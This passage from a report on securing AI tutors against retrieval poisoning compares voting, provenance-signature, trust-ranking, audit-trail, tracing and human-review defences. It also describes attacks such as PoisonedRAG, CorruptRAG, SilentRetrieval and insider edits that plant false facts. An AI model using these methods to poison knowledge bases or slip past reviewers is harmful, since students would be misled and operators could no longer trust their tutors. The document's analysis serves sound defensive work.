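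ReliabilityRAG (Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a later defence for web search, and three of RobustRAG's developers worked on it. It considers how reliable each passage appears. In general, when votes are weighted, the leading answer survives if its lead is more than twice the total weight of the replaced passages. Weighting helps only if an attacker can't easily obtain a high weight. Xiang and colleagues had deliberately ignored search rank and date in RobustRAG because attackers can manipulate both.

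Jiao and colleagues compared these methods with their own. They used PoisonedRAG's passages, ten candidates per question and Llama-2-13B. The table gives the range of attack success rates across three datasets.

| Defence | Three of ten planted | Five of ten planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| RobustRAG | 20–33% | 62–76% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 12–18% | 30–48% |
| GuardRAG | 3–12% | 2–8% |

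The voting methods did much worse once half of the passages were false, as the calculation predicts. GuardRAG did not get worse, because a larger group of similar passages is easier to find. However, its developers ran the comparison and chose an attack that suits it. A single planted passage, which RobustRAG handles well, would have been a much harder test for GuardRAG.

RobustRAG hardly helped with GPT-4o. With three planted passages, the attack succeeded for 24% to 30% of questions, compared with 22% to 32% without a defence. With five, RobustRAG did worse than no defence on two of the three datasets. A stronger model may be able to identify the less plausible account when it reads all the passages together, but RobustRAG makes it read each passage separately.

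Jiao and colleagues also measured the time and tokens each defence used per question. RobustRAG took 12.0 seconds and 1,476 tokens, ReliabilityRAG 11.3 seconds and 1,979 tokens, and GuardRAG 7.7 seconds and 408 tokens. They give no time for an undefended system, so the defences can be compared only with each other. Even GuardRAG's 7.7 seconds could be a noticeable wait in a conversation with a tutor.

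### When the majority is wrong

A vote finds the most common answer among the passages, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose older guidebooks all say the mill opened in 1864, but a historian has recently found a deed proving it opened in 1846. Four guidebook passages would outvote the historian's even without an attack, and the guarantee would then apply to the wrong year. CorruptRAG's planted passages are written to look like this kind of correction. Voting resists them because it ignores a passage's claim that other sources are outdated, but this means it also ignores that claim when it is true.

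Obscure facts cause a different problem, because few passages may support the correct answer. If only the textbook gives the year, 1846 has one vote and a lead of one, too little to withstand the replacement of even one passage. One added false passage ties the vote, and two outvote the textbook. With RobustRAG's standard settings, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers. If all ten passages produce an answer and only one gives 1846, RobustRAG drops the year before the model writes its final response, even without an attack. If only the textbook and one planted passage produce answers, both years remain, and the model has to choose between them without seeing either passage. The CorruptRAG study's check of Natural Questions suggests that such shortages may be common.

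Copies weaken the guarantee most, because k′ counts passages, while an attacker may need only one successful edit. Suppose someone changes the date on a wiki page to 1864, and a mirror of the page and a newspaper article then copy it. If the tutor retrieves all three along with the textbook and a local history, the false year wins the vote 3 to 2, although one edit produced all three votes for it and two independent sources contradict it. A long handout can also count as several votes if the software has cut it into several passages.

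GuardRAG removes copies only if their embeddings are almost identical, so it would probably keep the newspaper's passage, which is worded differently. A better rule would give each original source one vote. The textbook and the local history would then outvote the wiki 2 to 1, and k′ would count the sources an attacker controls, not the passages. To apply this rule, the system needs to know that the mirror and the newspaper both got their date from the wiki, which it can't reliably work out from their text.

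## Signatures, provenance records and audit trails

Someone has to record where each document came from when it enters the knowledge base. Software needs this *provenance record* to count a mirror and a newspaper that copied the same wiki as one source. It can also use the record to check later whether the document has changed. An audit trail built on these records lets an operator find out how a false passage got in and which answers used it.

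### Making and checking a record

Suppose a teacher uploads the mill textbook as a PDF. The school's software extracts the text and *normalises* it, which means putting it into a standard form with one kind of line break, single spaces and no invisible characters. Otherwise two copies with the same words could produce different hashes. The software then calculates the hash, usually with a standard function called SHA-256:

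h = SHA-256(normalise(text))

The hash is 256 bits long whether the text is a sentence or a book. If someone changes 1846 to 1864 in the text, the new hash looks nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same hash.

The software puts the hash into a record with other facts about the document.

| Field | Entry for the mill textbook | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
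| File hash | Calculated from the PDF | Detects any change to the file |
| Text hash | Calculated from the normalised text | Detects a change in the words |
| Source | Publisher's website, second edition | Identifies copies with the same origin |
| Derived from | Nothing known | Names a wiki or book that the document copied |
| Dates | Publication and download | Shows which version the school has |
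| Approver | A history teacher's account | Shows who accepted the document |

A *digital signature* then protects the record. The signer has two keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have:

s = Sign(private key, record)

Verify(public key, record, s) = valid or invalid

The signed record, called an *attestation*, binds the document's content to its source and date. At ingestion, the software recalculates the document's hash, compares it with the one in the record and verifies the signature. If either check fails, the software rejects the document or holds it for human review.

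These checks have to be repeated, because someone may alter the document after it arrives. Software can combine the hashes of all the files in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat the process until one hash is left, the *Merkle root*. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), an experiment on programs written by language models, includes instructions for recalculating the SHA-256 hashes and rebuilding the roots, which change if even one file is added, altered or removed. Readers can also verify a signed time stamp from an outside authority without going online. A school's software could compare the root every night and look for the altered document only if the root had changed.

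A signature on the PDF doesn't cover the passages and embeddings that software makes from it, so someone with access to the database could change a stored passage while the PDF still passed every check. Software developers have a similar problem when they turn source code into a finished program. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), which proposes a provenance defence for embedding stores, describes some of their solutions. With sigstore, a developer signs the finished program. In-toto adds a signed statement for each step that produced it, so a user can check the whole sequence. An AI tutor's operator could sign similar statements for extracting the text, splitting it into passages and calculating the embeddings.

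### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the record and that nobody has changed the record since. If the document's hash also matches the record, the document is the one the signer had. *Beyond the Document* (2026) notes that a signature authenticates the signed statement, not the correctness of the facts behind it. For example, if a publisher signs a textbook with a misprinted year, the signature is still valid.

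What a signature proves depends on who signs. A publisher's signature shows that a book came from that publisher, but few school materials have one. Patil describes the same shortage in government, where the US Government Publishing Office signs Federal Register documents but most agencies have no system for signing theirs. A school would therefore have to sign most files itself when teachers upload them. Its signature would prove only that a staff account accepted that copy on that date. If a teacher uploaded an altered copy of an open textbook, the school's signature would reveal any later changes but not the original alteration.

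Anyone who steals a private key can sign as its owner. The school can revoke the key, but it must then decide which existing signatures to trust. It can't rely on the dates in the records, because the thief may have backdated them. A time stamp from an outside service is more reliable, since the thief can't obtain one for a past date. The school can keep documents stamped before the theft and review the rest.

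### Harmless changes

Hashes defeat split-view poisoning, in which a page changes after the maintainer saw it, because the downloader can check that the file is the same one. If a stranger buys a closed museum's domain and replaces its history of a mill with a new one, the hash won't match and the software will reject the page.

However, correcting a comma changes a document's hash as completely as inserting a false date. Carlini and colleagues checked the CC-3M image collection and found no malicious replacements, but a strict hash rule would have rejected 62% of the images still online.

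Text is easier to handle, because software can ignore spacing and leave out menus and advertisements before it calculates the hash. This normalisation can remove too much, since a rule that also dropped digits would give 1846 and 1864 the same hash. It also doesn't help with honest revisions. If the museum had stayed open and corrected a mistake on its page, the software would have rejected the correction until someone compared the two versions.

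A school can avoid most of these false alarms by keeping its own copy of each approved page. A few hundred pages of text take up hardly any space, unlike billions of images. Copyright may still be an obstacle, and the school's copy will miss any corrections to the original until someone approves a newer version.

### Ranking by trust

An operator can refuse all documents of uncertain origin, or admit them and make them harder to retrieve. Patil's RAGShield does some of both. In its first version, from April 2026, the software checks each document's hash and signature on arrival and assigns it to a trust tier, with authoritative sources at the top. The retriever then multiplies similarity by trust:

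score′(q, d) = sim(q, d) × trust(d)^α

The exponent α determines how much trust matters. At α = 0 trust has no effect, and at α = 1 the retriever multiplies the two numbers directly. In the mill example, suppose α = 1, documents signed by the school have a trust of 0.8, and unsigned ones have a trust of 0.1.

| Passage | Similarity | Trust | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage (1864), signed by a compromised insider | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.704 |
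| Textbook chapter on the mill (1846) | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.656 |
| Textbook life of the founder (1846) | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.608 |
| Textbook chapter on the river, without a date | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.560 |
| The same planted passage, unsigned | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.088 |

The planted passage would rank first on similarity alone. Without a signature, it drops to last place, so the tutor retrieves two textbook passages and answers 1846. If an insider signs it, it ranks first again. The tutor would still retrieve the textbook's chapter on the mill in second place, so the model would have to choose between two years. If the insider also signed a second false passage with a similarity of 0.85, that passage would score 0.680 and push the textbook out of the results.

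Trust values this far apart have nearly the same effect as refusing unsigned documents. The unsigned passage loses to any signed passage with a similarity above

0.88 × (0.1 / 0.8)^α

which depends strongly on α:

| α | Similarity a signed passage needs to rank higher |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.11 |

At α = 1, a signed passage about something quite different from the mill might be similar enough to rank first. An accurate but unsigned local history would also rank below it. Adding correct passages weakened most attacks in the laboratory, but with this ranking they would help only once signed.

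*TrustRAG* (2026) describes a related design that stores records on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that are hard to alter. The system ranks passages by both relevance and verified credibility, and gives each answer a certificate that anyone can check. If the hashes don't match, it doesn't answer. A student then gets no false answer, but an attacker who could damage a single record might be able to stop the tutor from answering at all.

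### The RAGShield tests

A signature doesn't stop an insider, so RAGShield also compares each new document with those already in the collection. It looks for statements that contradict authoritative sources, claims that no other source supports and numbers that differ from those in existing documents. Patil tested the first version with 500 passages from Natural Questions, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table gives attack success rates for the whole system and for two of its parts.

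| Attacker | No defence | Signature checks only | Comparison with other documents only | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger of a trusted source | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker who hides text in files | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

Signature checks stopped everyone without valid credentials and made no difference to the two insiders.

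The 0% attack success rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded for only 8% to 13% of the questions, a far lower rate than PoisonedRAG's on the same dataset. With 200 questions, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Comparison with other documents was enough to stop every attack, so these tests can't show what signatures add. Patil concludes that RAGShield outperformed the voting defence RobustRAG against both kinds of insider, but his results give 0% for both systems.

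Patil simulated the rival defences from their published methods, and he also simulated the signatures, using *HMACs*. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) defines an HMAC as a short tag calculated from a record and a secret key, which a verifier checks with the same key. Anyone who can check the tag can therefore also forge one. The experiment shows what happens after a check passes or fails, but it does not test whether an organisation could issue, protect and revoke real signing keys.

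RAGShield did worse when the false text was already in the collection. With up to 2% of the existing documents poisoned, no attack succeeded. At 5% the success rate was 5.7%, and from 10% to 20% it was 12.9% (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 22.7%). This happens because a new false document may agree with an old one. A school therefore needs to check its existing course folders before it adopts such a system.

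RAGShield did worst against insiders who altered existing documents. Patil replaced 20 documents with copies in which one number had changed, for example from 1788 to 1789. The attack succeeded for 17.5% of the questions because RAGShield compared only new documents with the rest of the collection. He recommends recording every document's hash when the system goes live, regularly checking the collection against authoritative sources and requiring a new attestation for any change. Hashes should catch this attack as long as the insider can't also replace the recorded values, but Patil didn't repeat the test with hashes in place.

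In a revised version of the paper, Patil compares individual numbers instead of whole documents. Embeddings are of little use for this. When he changed a tax deduction by $50,000, the embeddings of the two versions still had a similarity of 0.9998. The revised software extracts amounts and percentages, works out what each refers to and looks for the same figure in other sources. It caught all 430 attacks that he made from US tax documents, whereas a filter based on embeddings missed 82% of them. Detection fell to 69% against attackers who knew how the software worked and, for instance, wrote numbers as words.

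A similar check would flag a new handout that gives a date as 1864 when the textbook gives 1846. It could not determine which date is right, so it would also flag a historian's correction. A history tutor would need its own extraction rules, since Patil's roughly 120 patterns cover taxes, benefits and similar subjects. The rate of false alarms is hard to predict. Patil reports none in 100 passages, but those passages contained no figures of the kind the software is designed to detect.

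### When only part of the collection is signed

Few schools could obtain signatures for everything they use. Patil's first version has an encouraging formula for this situation. If p is the share of the collection with verified provenance and ASR₀ is the attack success rate without a defence, then

ASR ≤ (1 − p) × ASR₀

Signing 90% of the documents would thus remove at least 90% of the danger.

Signing part of a collection does not necessarily reduce an attack's success rate in proportion, as the formula assumes. PoisonedRAG reported a 97% success rate with five planted passages per question in a collection of 2.7 million. If 90% of that collection were signed, an attacker could still plant five passages among the 270,000 unsigned ones. A retriever that treated signed and unsigned passages alike would return the planted ones as before, and the success rate would stay near 97%, whereas the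 formula gives a maximum of 9.7%.

The bound also fails if p is the chance of blocking each planted passage. Suppose the checks stop each of five passages with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

and one well-written passage is often enough. The formula would be correct if p were the share of targeted questions for which the tutor can't retrieve any unsigned text. A school therefore gains more from how it treats unsigned documents than from how many it signs. If it signs only the textbook and gives everything else a trust of 0.1, an outsider will find it hard to change the mill's date. If it signs nine files out of ten and searches the tenth on equal terms, the outsider needs only the tenth.

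### What an audit trail should record

Some false documents will pass every check, so the operator needs a log of both the files and the system's answers to reconstruct what happened.

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Upload | Account, approver, time, source, file and text hashes, identifiers of the resulting passages |
| Change or deletion | The same details, the reason, and a link to the old version |
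| Change of settings | Account, time, and the old and new instructions, trust values, permissions or keys |
| Answer | Time, question, answer, versions of the collection and the model, passages retrieved with their scores, passages cited |

Settings belong in the log because an intruder may change the tutor's instructions instead of a document.

An insider may try to remove the evidence. To make this visible, the software can include in each entry's hash the hash of the entry before it:

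cᵢ = SHA-256(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the two pieces are joined. Anyone who alters an old entry changes all the hashes after it. An insider with full control of the log could recalculate them or delete the latest entries, so the school should regularly send the newest hash to someone outside the insider's reach, such as another department or a time-stamping service.

Suppose a history teacher finds 1864 in twenty exam scripts. The operator searches the log for answers about the mill and sees that they all used a passage from the same handout. The upload entry shows which account added the handout and when, and a second search lists everything else that account has uploaded. The operator withdraws the handout, its passages and embeddings, and any summaries or quizzes the tutor generated from it. If an insider had altered the textbook instead, deleting it would remove the correct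 information too, so the operator would restore the previous version. Restoring an old copy of the whole collection is quicker, but it also discards the legitimate uploads made since. After the repair, the operator asks the tutor the same questions and uses the answer log to find the students who need a correction.

The log should list all retrieved passages, because the cited ones may not be those that shaped the answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, measure a passage's influence by removing it and having the model answer again:

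influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

In their worked example, one cited passage had little influence on the output, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed it noticeably. This is the only example, because the researchers switched the measurement off when they ran all 7,405 test questions. The cut-off for "influential" is usually the median for that question, so about half the passages will count as influential however little they affect the output. Measuring influence takes about eleven runs of the model per question when there are ten retrieved passages. A school could store the retrieved passages for every answer and measure influence only when someone disputes an answer.

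The answer log contains students' questions, which can be personal or embarrassing. The school can replace names with codes, store the key separately and delete the answer log sooner than the upload records. Once it has deleted the log, it can no longer find out who received a false answer.

### Tracing a false answer to its document

Looking up the retrieved passages by hand works for one question about the mill, but it takes much longer when ten passages per answer disagree or an attacker has planted several. Xu and colleagues classify four papers as defences at the knowledge base, and two of them describe ways to automate this search.

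One of the two is by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, whose method, RAGOrigin, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and has the model answer from one small group after another, beginning with the closest. It stops when half of the groups no longer lead to the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen candidates. RAGOrigin then scores each candidate text u:

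responsibility(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the similarity of the embeddings. SC measures how easily a small language model can predict the question from the text, and GC measures how easily the same model can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question. After all three are put on the same scale, an algorithm divides the candidates into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and the high-scoring group counts as poisoned.

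The researchers tested RAGOrigin on nine attacks, with 100 wrong answers for each attack and dataset. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, it classified 97% to 100% of the candidate texts correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine ones. After the researchers deleted the texts it flagged, the attacks succeeded on at most 1% of the questions. An earlier method, RAGForensics, did almost as well against attacks that plant a false answer but missed most of the texts that make a system refuse to answer. RAGOrigin remained effective when the attackers knew how it worked and padded their texts to lower the scores. Each search for poisoned texts took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors, which few schools have. Generating an answer took about 1.3 seconds.

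These are the best results of any method in this section, but they depend on a reported answer that is both wrong and the result of poisoning. The algorithm always divides the candidates into two groups, so it will flag some document even when the error came from the model's own training. Automatic deletion would then remove a harmless text. A dishonest student could also report the correct answer, "1846", as wrong, and the method would look for the passages that support it, which are in the textbook. The main experiments assume honest reports. A school should therefore use the result as a list of documents to inspect.

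*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second approach, TRACE, which doesn't need a report and examines the retrieved passages before the model answers. TRACE calculates how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin with "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, very common words and words from the question. If the same influential words turn up in several passages, it repeats the calculation with those words as the target and raises an alarm if the pattern persists.

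With its most sensitive settings, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all the models tested. The words it singled out included part of the attacker's answer in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and in more than 70% on HotpotQA. An operator could use those words to search the rest of the collection. Stricter settings gave the lowest false-alarm rate, about 8%. A compromise between the two settings detected more than 80% of attacks and raised a false alarm for 13% of clean questions.

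TRACE, like GuardRAG, can mistake agreement among genuine passages for poisoning. On 17 questions that Chen and colleagues selected because at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. A single planted passage can't trigger an alarm by itself, because even TRACE's sensitive settings require the same words to appear in three passages. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a school that rents a commercial model couldn't use it. RAGOrigin doesn't need this access, because it does its scoring with a separate small model.

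### Official guidance and law

The main standards bodies do not require schools to sign their course files, but several recommend the controls described here. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advise organisations to track where their data comes from, use hashes to detect changes and sign trusted versions. In the 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the software security non-profit OWASP recommends that operators of retrieval systems accept data only from verified sources, check the collection regularly for poisoning and keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter.

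Patil matches parts of RAGShield to 15 of the security controls in SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue for federal systems. Hash checks correspond to the control on information integrity, fresh attestations to the one on managing changes, and the query log to those on auditing. His main match, between provenance and a supply-chain control called SA-12, is out of date, because the current revision has withdrawn SA-12 in favour of a separate group of supply-chain controls that includes one on provenance. The catalogue was also written for information systems in general, so it gives no instructions for passages or embeddings.

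C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, publishes a voluntary standard for attaching signed records to media files. According to *VectorSmuggle*, such a record can link an image, video or sound recording to the device that made it and to its editing history. This could help a teacher who uploads a recorded lecture, but the software would have to check the record before transcribing the lecture, because a plain-text transcript does not carry the record.

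The EU AI Act is binding law, but it doesn't classify a tutor as high-risk merely because students use it. Its list of high-risk uses in education covers systems intended to decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating in tests. Evaluation counts even when the results are only used to steer a student's further learning. A tutor that grades essays, or tests students and uses the results to choose their next lessons, is therefore probably covered, while one that explains the history of the mill from a textbook probably isn't. The Act makes exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile individuals.

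The Act requires high-risk systems to have documentation of where their training and test data came from, protection against training-data poisoning, and automatic logs. It is unclear whether a knowledge base that a tutor only searches counts as training data under the Act. Its general accuracy and cybersecurity requirements would still apply to such a tutor, but they don't prescribe signatures or a format for provenance records.

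Once these duties apply, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a school. If someone uploads a false handout in September and nobody notices the error until the June exams, a log kept for only six months would no longer show who uploaded it.

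## Source restrictions and expert review

Provenance records show where a document came from, but a school still has to decide which sources to accept and who reviews the documents they supply. Source restrictions keep whole groups of writers out of the knowledge base. Experts then review the remaining documents, and a reviewer who looks up the dates in a document can catch a false one that a filter would miss.

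### Six ways to restrict sources

An *allowlist* names the only sources from which a system may take material. A school can combine one with five narrower restrictions.

| Restriction | Route it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of publishers | Open web pages, comments, handouts of unknown origin | Coverage of local subjects, and viewpoints outside the list |
| Official copies only | Altered mirrors, forks and re-uploaded textbooks | Texts that only a mirror still holds, and some offline access |
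| Fixed versions of articles | Vandalism and page swaps after approval | Freshness, because corrections don't arrive either |
| Waiting period for wiki revisions | Edits that other editors soon revert | Freshness, by the length of the wait |
| Random snapshot times | Edits timed to a known copying date | A slower and less regular snapshot |
| Separate staff and student stores | Students' files reaching other students | Good student work, until a teacher moves it across |

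An allowlist should name publishers or particular sections of a website. Approving a whole university domain would also approve anything strangers can post there. The Dark Sourcery campaign placed false phone numbers on university and government sites. Each entry also needs an expiry date, after which someone checks that the same organisation still owns the domain. Otherwise, the closed museum's domain would stay approved even after someone else bought it.

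Adding two good local histories to the list gives the tutor more correct passages, which weakened most attacks in the laboratory, but the tutor will also repeat their publishers' mistakes. The addition is probably worthwhile for most courses, because school staff can read two books before adding them.

Using only official copies is the least burdensome source restriction. A teacher who downloads an open textbook from its publisher gets the same book and avoids altered copies on other sites. The rule doesn't help if the error is in the official edition, or if a bad edit reached Wikimedia's own snapshot.

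Wikipedia gives every saved revision of an article its own address, so a teacher can read one revision and have the software import only that one. This keeps later vandalism out of the tutor, but it also keeps out later corrections.

With separate stores, the tutor may search a student's essay only in that student's own conversation. This doesn't stop an attacker using a teacher's stolen account, and anyone who carelessly moved a "model essay" from one store to the other would undo the protection.

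### Waiting periods and random snapshots

Both timing restrictions come from Carlini and colleagues, who proposed them as remedies for edits made just before a Wikipedia snapshot. The snapshot program could copy articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker would then not know when the program would reach an article, and would have to keep the false text in place for the whole period to be sure of success. If editors remove a bad edit after a time Δ, the share of articles protected is

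1 − Δ / length of the snapshot

With an average of 2.5 hours for Δ and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, the formula gives about 90%. The remaining 10% isn't comparable with the researchers' cautious 6.5% for the old, predictable process, because this formula is a simple average. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't repeat the edit from other accounts.

Copying pages in random order can't keep much more than 90% of false edits out of the snapshot. The researchers estimate that about 10% of reverts on English Wikipedia come more than a day after the edit, and a false sentence that survives the whole day will be in the snapshot no matter when the program copies the page.

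A waiting period also helps with some of these slower cases. The curator copies an article, holds the copy for a fixed time, and then applies any corrections made in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, editors make about half their reverts within 5 minutes. Lengthening the wait from 5 minutes to a day would cut the share of bad edits that remain from 50% to 10%.

The curator should accept these late corrections only from trusted moderators. Otherwise an attacker could delete accurate text during the waiting period, too late for anyone to restore it.

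A longer wait brings diminishing returns. In the Wikimedia engineer's count of all wikis, extending the wait from 48 hours to 30 days would have raised the share of reverted edits caught from 55% to only 70%, although many of the reverted edits were routine maintenance. Waiting doesn't catch false statements that nobody reverts. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to turn to quiet articles and to languages with fewer moderators, and an article about a small town's mill is likely to be quiet.

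A school that imports a few dozen wiki articles could have its software fetch them on a random day each month, hold the new revisions for a week and drop any that editors had reverted. A school that uses Wikimedia's monthly files can also wait a week, but it can't randomise the snapshot date, because Wikimedia chooses it.

### The Content Store for schools in England

The UK's Department for Education runs the Education Content Store, a curated collection for developers of educational AI. The UK government's *Teachers to get more trustworthy AI tech* announced the £4 million project, which was to pool curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil assessments. By February 2026 the plan had narrowed. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Pupils* (2026), the minister Baroness Smith of Malvern said the public test version would hold only publicly available material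 and no pupil work. The pilot had included a small amount of anonymised pupil work, with parents' written permission.

The Department for Education's *Licensing* (2026) gives a short list of sources for the store: the department itself; the school inspectorate Ofsted; the Standards and Testing Agency; the Education Endowment Foundation, which funds research on teaching; and Oak National Academy, which publishes lessons. The list is in effect an allowlist, so a stranger can't add a page to the store as they could to a wiki. They would have to get false text into one of these organisations' publications or into the store itself.

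Developers receive the material ready for retrieval. The Department for Education's *AIECS Public Serving API* (2026), the technical guide to the store, describes passages of about 500 tokens that software can filter by publisher or by labels such as a version number. A school's tutor could take passages from a single publisher and use only a version that a teacher has read. The arrangement also moves part of ingestion from the school to the department. If the department's software dropped a "not" while extracting a document, every tutor that used the passage would receive the same mistake.

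The department has published little about how it checks the collection. In answers to bidders in September 2024, it promised "quality assured" system prompts based on research evidence (Contracts Finder, 2024). Those prompts are instructions for a language model, so the promise doesn't cover who reads the documents, how often they are updated or how a false one would be withdrawn. The minister also promised a full report on the pilot by the end of the academic year. According to the UK government's *AI in education*, hackathons in June 2025 tested how the store affected the performance of AI tools. Better performance in those tests would not show that the collection is hard to tamper with.

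Curation has already limited what the store covers. Faculty, a company that worked on the prototype, reports in *AI's role in education* that participants in an earlier hackathon wanted more datasets, including exam specifications and examples of student work. Student work is hard to share because of privacy, and it is also the kind of material an outsider could most easily influence.

There is still no evidence of how the store performs when an AI tutor draws on it. The Department for Education is supporting five organisations from June to December 2026 to learn how developers use the store, but its *Advanced Support Programme* (2026) excludes projects that involve AI tutors or chatbots for pupils. Other users may build on the store without joining the programme.

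### Review of additions, changes and answers

Expert review can take place at three points. The first is before ingestion, when a reviewer reads the text that the software extracted from a new document and decides whether to admit it. Reviewers can't check every sentence of a long textbook, but a history teacher, for example, could check the dates, names and figures that students are likely to ask about, using a source that doesn't depend on the new document. If the document is a research paper, the reviewer could also search for retractions.

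Reviewing only the changes is much quicker. Software compares the new version of a document with the approved one and shows the reviewer the words that differ. A reviewer could easily miss a false year in a 300-page book, but is more likely to notice it when the software shows that "1846" has become "1864". The reviewer still has to look up which year is right.

Some wikis review changes before most readers see them. On English Wikipedia, administrators can place an article under *pending changes* protection, which hides edits by new or unregistered users from most readers until an experienced editor accepts them. German Wikipedia applies a similar rule to nearly all its articles. The reviewers look mainly for vandalism and other obvious problems, so an accepted edit can still contain a wrong date. To benefit from this review, a tutor that copies such a wiki has to use the last accepted version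 of each article, which may not be the newest.

The third kind is a review of answers, which the Moodle tutor requires only for quizzes and study guides. A quiz puts each fact next to its question, so a teacher may notice a wrong year there that they missed in a long handout. Ostrowska and colleagues also let teachers export approved quizzes to Moodle's permanent question bank. If a teacher approves and exports a quiz with the wrong year, the error can stay in the question bank after the operator deletes the handout it came from.

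Nobody in an ordinary school can approve every chat answer, but software can ask the tutor a fixed list of questions after each change to the knowledge base and report any answer that differs from the teacher's. Fifty questions would cover only 2.5% of a course with 2,000 checkable facts, but they would protect it better than that suggests, because a teacher would choose the same questions that an attacker can predict from the syllabus and old exam papers.

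### The arithmetic of spot checks

A school with a large collection may be tempted to read a random sample instead of every document. Suppose 5 of its 10,000 documents are bad, and a reviewer who recognises every bad document reads 500 at random. Each bad document has a 95% chance of being outside the sample, so

P(at least one found) ≈ 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

In more than three cases out of four, the reviewer would find nothing and might conclude that the collection was clean.

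| Documents read | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22.6% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 4,500 | 95% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Even after reading 4,500 documents, the reviewer would almost certainly have missed at least one of the five. Finding one is still useful, because the audit trail may show that the same account uploaded the others.

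A school has to check each document as it arrives, because planted documents are rare and one may be enough to change an answer. Sampling works well for measuring common mistakes. If 10% of the documents contained an ordinary error, a sample of 500 would include about 50 of them. At ten minutes per document, reading that sample would take about 83 hours, while a school that adds 20 documents a week could read all the new ones in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

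Documents that were in the collection before reviews began still need review. A reviewer could start with the ones the tutor retrieves most often, according to its answer log. A false handout about an obscure topic would be reviewed last, but it would also have misled the fewest students.

### How well reviewers recognise planted text

The calculation assumed a perfect reviewer. Qian (2026) tested how suspicious planted passages look to people in *SilentRetrieval*. The attack starts with a genuine passage on the right subject, adjusts its wording so that the retriever will still return it, and adds a sentence with the false claim in the same style. Three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia judged whether passages would be likely to survive a first review of new pages. They reviewed 50 of these passages, laid out as Wikipedia paragraphs, and 50 from each of two older attacks.

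| Attack | Judged likely to survive |
|---|---|
| SilentRetrieval | 78% |
| PoisonedRAG | 34% |
| Older attack that swaps words without regard to fluency | 12% |

The study is small, and the volunteers may not resemble the people who patrol Wikipedia. They saw no account history or surrounding article, and nobody could return to a passage later. The study included no genuine paragraphs, so it's impossible to tell whether an honest newcomer's writing would have done better than 78%.

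In a second test, which did include genuine text, ten people with experience of language-processing research rated 600 documents, 150 from each of three attacks and 150 genuine ones. They marked as suspicious 7.3% of the genuine documents, 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 83.3% of those from the older attack. The gap between SilentRetrieval and genuine text could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064), but Qian doesn't claim that the two are indistinguishable.

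At these rates, reviewers' suspicions would be a poor way to find planted documents in a real collection. If 5 of 10,000 documents were planted, reviewers would flag about 730 genuine documents and, on average, fewer than one planted document.

Imperfect reviewers also weaken a spot check. If a reviewer reads a share f of the collection and recognises a bad document with probability r, then for five bad documents

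P(at least one found) ≈ 1 − (1 − f × r)⁵

Suppose the chance r that a reviewer recognizes a bad document they read is 0.22, the share of SilentRetrieval passages that the Wikipedia editors expected a review to stop. Reviewers who read 5% of the documents would then find at least one bad one 5% of the time, and reviewers who read all of them would do so 71% of the time. If r were 0.9, the figures would be 21% and over 99.9%.

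Reviewers might get closer to 0.9 by looking facts up. In both of Qian's tests, people judged how a passage read. The ten raters scored whether it appeared factual, not whether its claim was true. A history teacher who checks the mill's opening year against a town record can catch a wrong date even if nothing in the prose seems suspicious. A second reviewer who only reads the passage would add little, because the three editors mostly agreed with one another and so would tend to miss the same passages.

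### Human supervision in the LearnLM trial

In the most thorough review of answers, a person approves each message before a student sees it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a classroom trial of this method with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools, who used Eedi's online mathematics platform. When a student in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's language model for teaching. In the LearnLM chats, a human tutor could send each draft unchanged, edit it or replace it.

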